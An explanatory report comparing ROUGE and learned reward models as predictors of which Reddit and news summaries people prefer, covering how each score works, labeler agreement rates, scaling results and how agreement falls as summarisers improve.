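# Learned reward models and ROUGE as predictors of which summary people prefer

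## ROUGE, learned reward models and how they are checked against people

Automatic summarisation means having a computer write a short version of a longer text. No text has a single correct summary, so developers need some way to judge whether a summariser has improved. They can ask people, but that is slow and expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training a summariser at OpenAI on human judgements that took thousands of hours of paid work to collect. Most researchers have therefore used an automatic score instead, which is useful only to the extent that it predicts which summaries people would choose.

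ROUGE and learned reward models have both been used to predict which summary people prefer. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's choices between summaries, and it scores each summary's quality with one number. The reward model has usually predicted preferences better, though its lead varies a good deal with the kind of text, the quality of the summaries and the way prediction is measured.

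### How ROUGE works

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that compare a candidate summary with a reference summary, the human-written summary that comes with a dataset. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, or bigrams. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

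Each comparison gives three numbers. For ROUGE-1, let m be the number of matching words, where a word that occurs twice in the reference can match at most twice. Then:

- recall = m ÷ the number of words in the reference
- precision = m ÷ the number of words in the candidate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 uses the same formulas with bigrams in place of words. In ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest shared series.

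Recall alone favours long summaries, since an extra word can add a match but never remove one, while precision alone favours very short summaries. If the reference is "The council rejected the new bridge plan", the candidate "The council rejected" has a precision of 1.0 although it omits what the council rejected. Its recall is 3/7, or 0.43, and F1 combines the two into 0.60. Software such as the ROUGE code documented by PyTorch, a machine-learning library, returns all three numbers. Papers differ in which they report, and two ROUGE figures are comparable only if they are of the same variant. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) used recall, while many other papers use F1.

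The same reference, which has seven words and six bigrams, illustrates what affects the scores. This example ignores capital letters and leaves out stemming, an optional step that reduces words to a common stem so that "plan" matches "plans".

Candidate A is "The council approved the new bridge plan". Six of its seven words match the reference, so precision and recall are both 6/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.86. Changing one word breaks two of the six bigrams ("council rejected" and "rejected the"), so ROUGE-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Candidate B is "Councillors voted the crossing proposal down". Only "the" matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.15. Candidate C, "The new bridge plan rejected the council", uses exactly the words of the reference in a nonsensical order.

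| Candidate | True to the reference? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The council approved the new bridge plan" | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B: "Councillors voted the crossing proposal down" | Yes | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| C: "The new bridge plan rejected the council" | No | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

(All values are F1.)

The only accurate candidate scores lowest on every variant. ROUGE gives the same weight to a word that carries the meaning of the sentence as to a word that could be replaced by a synonym. Candidate C loses points on ROUGE-L for its word order but still scores far above B.

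The example is deliberately unfavourable to ROUGE. Real summaries that share many words with a reference tend to share its content too. More references would also help. If a second person had written "Councillors voted down the bridge", candidate B would have a ROUGE-1 of 0.73 against that version. But most large summarisation datasets have only one reference for each text (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*), so each summary is scored against one person's choice of words.

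ROUGE compares the candidate summary only with the reference, not with the source text. If the reference leaves out the main point of the newspaper article about the council, a candidate that includes that point gains nothing and loses some precision.

### How a reward model works

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a GPT-3-style language model that had learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. They trained it further to imitate reference summaries, then added one new layer that outputs a single number, the score r, and trained the whole network on human choices. They did this at several sizes, and the two that matter most have 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

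The choices came from labelers, whom the researchers paid to compare or rate summaries. Before seeing the original post, a labeler wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions put the essence of the post first, followed by clarity and accuracy, with brevity and style further down. The published dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons.

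For each comparison the network scores both summaries, and training lowers the following loss:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first summary. If d is 1, e^(−1) is 0.37, so the predicted probability is 1 ÷ 1.37, or 73%.

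| r(preferred) − r(rejected) | Predicted chance of the person's actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

When the model already scores the preferred summary much higher than the other, the loss is small and the pair changes the network very little. Most of the learning comes from pairs that the model scores closely or puts in the wrong order. Only new human judgements can show whether people choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1.

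Böhm and colleagues had used the same choice model a year earlier. They wrote the probability as e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives σ(r₁ − r₂). They derived their comparisons from ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. Five summaries make ten pairs, so the 2,500 ratings gave 5,000 comparisons, minus any ties. They also tried training the network to reproduce the ratings directly, but learning from pairs generally worked better.

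The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged 0. They had removed Reddit summaries that were too short or too long, and later found that these scored on average more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept. A gap of 0.5 means predicted odds of e^0.5, about 1.6 to 1, in favor of the higher-scoring summary. This interpretation is safest for two summaries of the same post, because the training never compared summaries of different posts.

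The reward model takes the source text and the candidate summary as inputs and needs no reference, so it can score summaries of texts that nobody has summarised. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts with usable human summaries, but could train their final summariser on a pool of 287,790 posts because the reward model scored its output. Because the source is an input, the score can also, in principle, fall when a summary contradicts the text, as candidate A does.

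ROUGE has the advantage of requiring no training, so the same calculation applies to a Reddit post, a news story or a legal judgment. A reward model is trained on a particular set of texts, summaries and labeler preferences. Its scores may become less reliable under distribution shift, that is, when the texts or summaries it evaluates differ from those in its training data.

### Why summarisation became the test case

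ROUGE had two jobs in summarisation research, and a reward model could replace it in both.

Bhandari and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ROUGE had been the standard in most summarisation papers for nearly 20 years, and that the great majority of those papers used only automatic scores. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) attributes ROUGE's wide adoption to its high correlations with human scores on data from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation contests in the early 2000s. That evidence was narrow, and Kryscinski, Keskar and colleagues observed in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) that the DUC setting differed substantially from the one in which researchers now build and test summarisers.

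ROUGE was also used to train summarisers. In reinforcement learning, a summariser writes a summary, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-reward summaries become more likely. Böhm and colleagues describe ROUGE as the most widely used reward for summarisers trained this way. The quality of the score matters more in training than in evaluation, because a flaw in a training score affects the summaries themselves and not just the reported results.

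Summaries also suit the comparison because people can judge them. Their quality is subjective enough that Stiennon and colleagues thought it hard to measure without human judgement, but anyone who reads the source can see whether a summary is wrong. A language model that writes summaries, called a policy in this literature, can also produce as many candidates as an experiment requires.

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. The TL;DR dataset consists of Reddit posts with short summaries that their posters wrote, usually after the letters "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Syed, Völske and colleagues released the original collection, *Webis-TLDR-17*, in 2017. It has about 4 million pairs of post and summary from 2006 to 2016. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from a list of forums that a general reader could follow, and only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would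 affect the judgements less. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. A typical post is a nervous request for advice before a first date, with a summary of a sentence or two.

CNN/DM consists of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article has one reference summary, made up of the highlights that the site printed alongside it. The test portion has 11,490 articles. For one of these, a report of Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto, the highlights are five short sentences giving the score, the aggregate result, a scoring record and the celebrations afterwards. These references have faults, some of them serious. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit partly because copying the opening sentences of a CNN/DM article already makes a strong summary, which leaves little room for improvement. They used the news articles to test how well their models carried over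 to a different kind of text.

### Three measures of fit with people

The simplest measure is the agreement rate. A labeler chooses between two summaries of the same text, and the agreement rate is the share of such pairs in which the chosen summary also has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. In practice, the highest achievable rate is well below 100%, because people disagree with each other. Two labelers in the training data of Stiennon and colleagues chose the same summary 72% of the time. A score with 70% agreement on such pairs therefore predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would.

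When people give ratings instead of choices, researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order. Kendall's is the closest to an agreement rate because it is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

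*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) describes two ways of applying a correlation, which give very different results. In both, several summarisers, or systems, each summarise the same set of texts.

- Summary-level correlation: for each text, correlate the scores of the different systems' summaries with their human ratings. Then average these correlations over all the texts.
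- System-level correlation: average each system's scores over all the texts, and do the same with its human ratings. Then correlate the two sets of averages, with one point for each system.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Three systems each summarise three texts. The figure before the slash is a human rating out of 7, and the figure after it is an automatic score.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
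|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 6 / 0.40 | 5 / 0.35 | 4 / 0.45 | 5 / 0.40 |
| System Y | 3 / 0.45 | 3 / 0.10 | 6 / 0.50 | 4 / 0.35 |
| System Z | 5 / 0.20 | 1 / 0.45 | 3 / 0.25 | 3 / 0.30 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages for people and for the score both rank X first, Y second and Z third, so the system-level correlation is 1.0. Within individual texts, the score is almost no help in predicting which summary people prefer. On Texts 1 and 2, the summary that people liked least gets the highest score. The correlations for the three texts average to 0, which is the summary-level correlation. The score agrees with people on five of the nine pairs of summaries, or 56%.

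Averaging the score over many texts makes it more reliable, because errors that favour a system on some texts tend to cancel errors that hurt it on others. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 texts shrinks the typical error to a tenth of its size on a single text. Averaging does not reduce an error that always goes the same way, such as a constant advantage for systems that copy the wording of the source.

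ROUGE shows the same pattern on real data, in a milder form. Deutsch and colleagues used human ratings of 16 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles and found that ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of about 0.6 at system level and 0.3 at summary level. The summary-level correlation is the relevant one for training, because a summariser in reinforcement learning receives its reward one summary at a time. Böhm and colleagues argue that ROUGE's weakness at this level severely misleads the training. The summary-level correlation also matters to anyone who uses a score to pick the best of several generated summaries of one text.

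The gap between the two levels can reverse. On summaries made by copying whole sentences from the article, Bhandari and colleagues found that most automatic scores did better at summary level than at system level.

The claim that ROUGE ranks systems well also needs qualifying. A system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are systems, and with 16 systems the uncertainty is large. On those same ratings, Deutsch and colleagues estimated that ROUGE-2 puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order (95% confidence interval), though they thought the true figure was unlikely to lie at either extreme. The correlation also depends on which systems are included, because a set that ranges from very bad to very good is easy to rank. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, therefore looked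 only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores were as close together as they commonly are in practice. For those pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was near 0.

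## Agreement with people on pairs of Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their two reward models, ROUGE and several simpler scores agreed with labelers on which of two Reddit summaries was better. The larger reward model agreed with a labeler on about 70% of pairs, about as often as a second labeler did. ROUGE agreed on about 57%, little or no better than always picking the longer summary.

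### Why both summaries came from the same model

In each pair, the same policy wrote both summaries at the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the policy chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, a policy always chooses the most probable next token, so it writes the same summary of a post every time. The researchers used 0.7, which produces different summaries of the same post.

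Pairs of summaries from two different policies can be easier to predict, because a score can agree with people just by detecting which policy wrote each summary. Suppose people prefer policy X to policy Y on 80% of posts, and X always writes longer summaries. Choosing the longer summary would then give 80% agreement, even if length had nothing to do with why people prefer X. When both summaries come from the same policy, a score can only do well by picking up differences between individual summaries.

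The remaining differences are often small, and people disagree about many of them. Over the whole project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs contained two high-temperature summaries from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning, while the easiest contained a supervised model's summary and the reference summary.

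In one hard case, a woman posts that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite expresses, but also covers her worries about the bridal party. The other accurately describes her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law but leaves out everything else. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second, so no score could agree with all of them.

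### How the researchers obtained the labels

Agreement with labelers is only worth measuring if the labelers judge carefully. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, then recruited labelers through a freelancing website and two labeling companies. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept, though the weakest performers were later dismissed. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers with each other.

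For each labeler, the researchers estimated the confidence level on the nine-point scale above which they could expect to agree with that person 80% of the time. They used only labels above that level when choosing among candidate reward models, but used all the labels for training. Less confident labels were less useful for training, yet leaving them out made the reward model worse.

On pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points, one standard error), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). The difference is within the margin of error, which suggests that labelers had learned what the researchers wanted well enough to agree with them about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

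Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness or oversight. When researchers discussed pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%, although people can also persuade one another to agree. On pairs with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the most common choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair because they preferred to spend the money on labeling more pairs.

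### What each score predicted

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a labeler's choice matched that of another judge or an automatic score, with standard errors. The range within two standard errors of each percentage is a rough 95% confidence interval.

| Compared with one labeler | Summaries from the 1.3B supervised model | Summaries from the 6.7B supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Several other labelers combined | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.9 |
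| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Length | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Copying | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 |
| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 58.7 ± 2.0 | 54.5 ± 1.2 |

The length score is higher for the longer summary. The copying score is higher for the summary that takes a larger share of its word pairs, in order, from the post. Log probability measures how likely a supervised model is to write a given summary word for word. It needs no reference summary and no human comparisons, so it is a natural alternative to both ROUGE and a reward model.

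On summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, the larger reward model agrees with labelers 12.8 percentage points more often than ROUGE does. This gap is about ten times its standard error if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The reward model beats the 50% expected from guessing by 19.7 points and ROUGE beats it by 6.9, so the reward model's improvement over guessing is nearly three times as large. The reward model's rate of agreement with labelers cannot be distinguished from a second labeler's.

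ROUGE and length have the same agreement rate on these summaries. On summaries from the smaller model, ROUGE does about three points better than length but only matches copying. So ROUGE, which needs a human-written reference for every post, does about as well as crude measurements that don't need one.

The word overlap that ROUGE measures carries some information about quality beyond length, but not much. ROUGE and length rank the same summary higher on 60.2% of pairs from the 6.7B model. If length were the only thing connecting ROUGE to the labelers' choices, ROUGE would match those choices on 0.602 × 0.569 + 0.398 × 0.431, or about 51% of pairs, but it matches them on 57%.

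The reference summaries probably explain part of ROUGE's weakness. In the post about the first date, the poster's own summary mentions a three-year relationship and being terrified, while the 6.7B supervised model's summary says that he met the girl a few days ago. All of these details are in the post, but only matches with the ones the poster chose raise a ROUGE score. When two candidates come from the same policy and have similar content, a few accidental word matches can decide which scores higher.

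Log probability tends to be lower for longer summaries, because every extra token multiplies a summary's probability by a number below 1. On pairs of the 6.7B model's summaries, log probability scored the shorter one higher about 73% of the time, while labelers preferred the longer one 57% of the time. It did better on summaries from the 1.3B model. There, the larger model's log probability was four points ahead of ROUGE, though the errors are too large to be sure of the order.

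The reward model had an advantage in this test. It had learned from the same kind of post and from labelers in the same project, and about 41% of its training comparisons were also between two summaries from one policy. ROUGE had no training. The result therefore shows how well a reward model can do under favourable conditions. The test also favoured ROUGE in one respect, because ROUGE's small lead over guessing disappears on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

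### Why agreement between labelers is not a ceiling

A predictor can score higher than 70.8%, the rate at which two labelers agreed, because it can agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other. Two labelers can disagree when either one makes an occasional slip or odd choice. A predictor that always gives the most common choice disagrees with a labeler only when that labeler chooses differently from most.

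Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated annotators to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each annotator sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the model's agreement with an annotator was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.16. The model's agreement remained higher than the annotators' in many variations, including some in which the annotators had different standards, but it was lower when they relied heavily on information that the model did not have.

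On pairs of Reddit summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the combined choice of several labelers matched a researcher's choice 84.4% of the time (± 3.3), while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Simple algebra gives an upper limit on agreement. The derivation and the figures that follow from it are original to this report; Stiennon and colleagues did not publish them. For a given pair, let p be the share of labelers who would choose the more popular summary, and let d = 2p − 1 be that summary's lead, which ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice.

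- Two labelers agree if both choose the popular summary or both choose the other one. The probability is p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²) ÷ 2.
- The best possible predictor always names the popular summary. It agrees with a labeler with probability p, which equals (1 + d) ÷ 2.

Let a be the rate at which two labelers agree, averaged over all pairs. From the first formula, the average of d² is 2a − 1. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. The average of d² is also never smaller than the square of the average of d, so the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). Putting these limits into the second formula gives:

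a ≤ best possible agreement ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

With an agreement rate of a = 0.708, the upper limit is (1 + √0.416) ÷ 2, or about 82%. Changing the agreement rate by one standard error (2.6 points) in either direction gives a limit of roughly 80% or 84%. The calculation assumes that the labelers choose independently and come from the same pool.

The best predictor would reach 82% only if every pair divided labelers in the same proportion, about 82 to 18. It would reach only 70.8% if labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. Real pairs vary, and Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give two examples from the same dataset in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. 22 labelers split 11 to 11 on a pair of summaries about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary on a pair about dating a married man.

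The true limit is therefore somewhere in between. In the table, several labelers combined predicted another labeler's choice 73.1% of the time, and a perfect predictor would do at least as well on the same pairs. If the limit for the whole set is between 73% and 82%, the reward model achieved roughly 61% to 85% of the possible improvement over guessing, and ROUGE achieved roughly 21% to 30%. So the reward model could still have room to improve even though it matched a single labeler.

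Related limits apply to accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) considered tasks in which every item has a correct answer that nobody can observe. They proved that, with many annotators, average accuracy is at most about the square root of the average agreement rate, as long as one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. For an agreement rate of 70.8%, the limit is 84%. They also proved that a model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the annotators, provided the model still tends towards the correct answer where the annotators are wrong. Their theory is hard to apply to a pair on which labelers split 11 to 11, because there may be no correct answer.

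### How accuracy grows with data and model size

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

These rates of improvement are slow. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 takes three doublings and adds about 3.3 points. The next 1.1 points would require another 64,000 comparisons, about as many as the whole project had already collected. But the trend implies that a 6.7B reward model trained on only 8,000 comparisons would still be well ahead of ROUGE.

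A 6.7B model is about 2.4 doublings larger than a 1.3B model, so the effect of size predicts a gain of 4.3 points. The measured gains in the table are 5.0 points on summaries from the smaller supervised model and 2.2 points on summaries from the larger one. Both are consistent with the prediction, given the standard errors.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication that used the same comparisons, also found that larger reward models were generally more accurate. But accuracy varied widely between batches of labels. Its 1B model agreed with labelers on 77.1% of the pairs in one batch and 50.8%, about chance, in another. Stiennon and colleagues had sent labelers summaries from a changing mixture of policies, so some batches may have contained harder pairs. A single accuracy figure for a reward model is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs used to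 measure it.

The replication's 6.9B model agreed with people on 76.5% of pairs with a confidence value of 9 and on 79.5% of pairs with a value of 1, even though *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes 1 as very low confidence. A likely explanation is that the scale runs in two directions. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as recording confidence that one summary is better "or the converse", so 1 and 9 may both mean very sure, but about opposite summaries. If so, the reward model does best on the pairs that people find clearest.

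### Whether the reward model only learns its labelers' habits

A reward model trained and tested on labelers' choices could score well by learning their habits, including bad ones, and high agreement alone cannot rule this out. For example, if labelers skim the text for a familiar phrase, a model that rewards the same phrase will agree with them.

An earlier project by an overlapping team, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), ran into this problem. The team trained a smaller language model with human feedback on Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each dataset. For each label, a person chose the best of four summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 96% of the time. This result worried the team, because it came from a model that had mostly learned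 to copy. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is much quicker than checking a paraphrase against the post. The reward model learned the preferences of labelers who relied on this shortcut. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the post to the reference summary 97% of the time.

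The labelers' choices also differed from the researchers' choices. Guessing among the four options would give 25% agreement. On Reddit summaries, pairs of researchers agreed 61% of the time and pairs of labelers 46%. A researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Both figures are well below the researchers' agreement with each other.

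However, when the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they judged 26 from the copying model to be accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model. The supervised model paraphrased more, but often swapped names or joined unrelated sentences. Labelers who preferred the copied text were avoiding these errors, but their preference did not show whether they would also value an accurate summary in new words.

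Stiennon and colleagues designed their labeling process in response to this failure. Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels continuously while the model was training, so poor labels could enter the training data before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them, and gave labelers much more training and feedback.

The agreement figures suggest that this worked, at least for copying. Labelers in the later project preferred the summary with more copied text on 56% to 58% of pairs, and the 6.7B reward model did so at a similar rate. If the reward model and the labelers had only this preference in common, they would agree on about 51% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model. The same calculation for length also gives about 51%. Neither preference alone comes close to explaining the 69.7% agreement, although tests with edited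 summaries show that the reward model favours length more than people do.

Researchers, whose labels were not the main source of training data, also judged some pairs from the 1.3B supervised model. The 6.7B reward model agreed with a researcher on 78.0% of pairs (± 3.9), compared with 59.1% (± 4.2) for ROUGE. So the reward model had not picked up preferences peculiar to the labelers. But the researchers had written the instructions and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them, so the reward model may have learned one research team's idea of a good summary, which other readers might not share.

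One peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), wrote that the paper had not tested its claim that ROUGE measures human satisfaction poorly. The reviewer pointed out that the new models did well on both human ratings and ROUGE, so the two might be closely related, and suggested that training on ROUGE might work just as well.

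A policy can have a good average ROUGE score even though ROUGE is a poor guide to which of its summaries is better. Average scores can also mislead. On Reddit posts, the human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, but labelers preferred their summaries. The agreement rates don't show whether training on ROUGE works as well as training on a learned reward model. Testing that requires people to judge summaries that ROUGE has helped to produce.

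That reviewer also wondered whether labelers should rate summaries one at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found them hard to use, because good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. Other reviewers complained that the method was not new, that important results were in the appendix, and that the paper lacked comparisons with other summarizers. Two of the four reviewers raised their scores after reading the authors' response.

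One NeurIPS reviewer asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affect the reward model. Gooding and Mansoor later examined part of this question by building four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the pairs that several people had labeled. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

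They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. This is a stronger test of the habits objection, since the experts took no part in the Reddit labeling. The figures are Kendall correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
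| Reward model, spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Reward model, random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Reward model, lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The models trained on high-agreement and randomly selected pairs beat ROUGE-1 on all four qualities the experts rated, which suggests they learned more than the habits of one group of labelers. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels predicted labelers' choices most accurately and did best on coherence and relevance, but it did worse than ROUGE-1 on consistency. The model trained on the most disputed pairs did worse than ROUGE-1 on every quality, because a reward model can learn little from labelers' choices when they disagree about which summary is better.

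## What happens to agreement when the summariser improves

The pairs so far came from supervised models, which had only learned to imitate reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the test with their 6.7B human-feedback model, trained further by reinforcement learning to score well on the 6.7B reward model. People liked its summaries more, but their choices between two of them were harder to predict. ROUGE agreed with labelers on 50% of these pairs, no better than guessing. The larger reward model agreed with them on 62%, about as often as a second labeler did.

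### Agreement on the better summaries

Both summaries in each pair again came from the same policy at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives agreement with one labeler and the standard errors. The last column gives the share of the lead over guessing that remained. For example, the 6.7B reward model's lead fell from 19.7 points to 12.3, so it kept 62%.

| Compared with one labeler | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B human-feedback model | Lead over guessing kept |
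|---|---|---|---|
| Several other labelers combined | 73.1 ± 2.9 | 66.0 ± 7.6 | 69% |
| Another labeler | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 50% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 62% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 42% |
| ROUGE | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | none |
| Length | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 84% |
| Copying | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 42% |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | none |
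| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 2.2 | none |

As the summariser improved, agreement with human preferences fell by 7.0 points for ROUGE and 7.4 points for the larger reward model, so the gap between them hardly changed. But ROUGE started only 6.9 points above chance, so the drop left it at about chance level. The larger reward model started much further above chance and kept more than half of that margin.

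Labelers' agreement fell from 20.8 percentage points above chance on the supervised model's summaries to 10.4 on the human-feedback model's. On these figures, the larger reward model kept pace with the labelers. Its margin above chance was 95% of theirs on the supervised model's summaries and 118% on the human-feedback model's. ROUGE's margin fell from 33% of the labelers' to zero.

The labelers' agreement rate of 60.4% is the weak point in this comparison. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 72%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the earlier rate of 70.8%. The interval is wide because measuring agreement between labelers takes at least two labels for the same pair, and the researchers usually collected only one. About 70 independent pairs would give the labelers' standard error of 5.9 points, while about 530 would give the reward model's 2.1.

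If the labelers' true rate is one standard error higher, at 66.3%, the reward model's lead is only three quarters of theirs. If their true rate is one standard error lower, the reward model's lead is nearly three times theirs. The data are therefore consistent with the reward model either keeping pace with people or falling somewhat behind.

Agreement among the researchers also suggests that people agree less about these summaries. It was about 65% on pairs from a single reinforcement-learning policy, compared with 73% on pairs from the 1.3B supervised model. If labelers also agree 65% of the time on the policy's pairs, their agreement is 15 points above chance, and the reward model's margin over chance is 82% as large.

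The comparison between the reward model and ROUGE doesn't depend on the labelers' figure. The larger reward model is ahead of ROUGE by 12.4 points, or about four standard errors, and ahead of guessing by almost six standard errors.

The smaller reward model did worse. Its agreement rate fell by ten points, to a level statistically indistinguishable from always picking the longer summary. Length was the only predictor in the table whose agreement rate barely fell, so labelers still had a consistent preference that a very crude score could detect. ROUGE's agreement rate was 5.9 points below length's, a gap of about two standard errors.

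Log probability's agreement with labelers fell below 50%, though only by about one standard error. Its bias towards short summaries is enough to explain this. The larger supervised model's log probability was higher for the shorter summary on about 70% of pairs, while labelers preferred the longer one on 56%. If length were the only link between them, they would agree on 0.304 × 0.558 + 0.696 × 0.442, or about 48% of pairs, and they agreed on 47%. For the supervised model's summaries, the same calculation gives 47%, but they actually agreed on 54%. Log probability therefore carried some information about quality beyond length when the summaries were worse, and apparently none once they improved.

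### Better summaries are harder to tell apart

Agreement is lower partly because good summaries of the same post differ less in quality. Labelers who rated summaries from 1 to 7 gave an overall score of 7 to 45% of those from the 6.7B human-feedback model and 20% of those from the 6.7B supervised model. If the scores of two summaries were independent, both would get a 7 in about 20% of the human-feedback model's pairs and 4% of the supervised model's. The real shares are probably higher, because some posts are easier to summarise than others. They may also differ for summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.7, since the labelers rated summaries sampled at 0.

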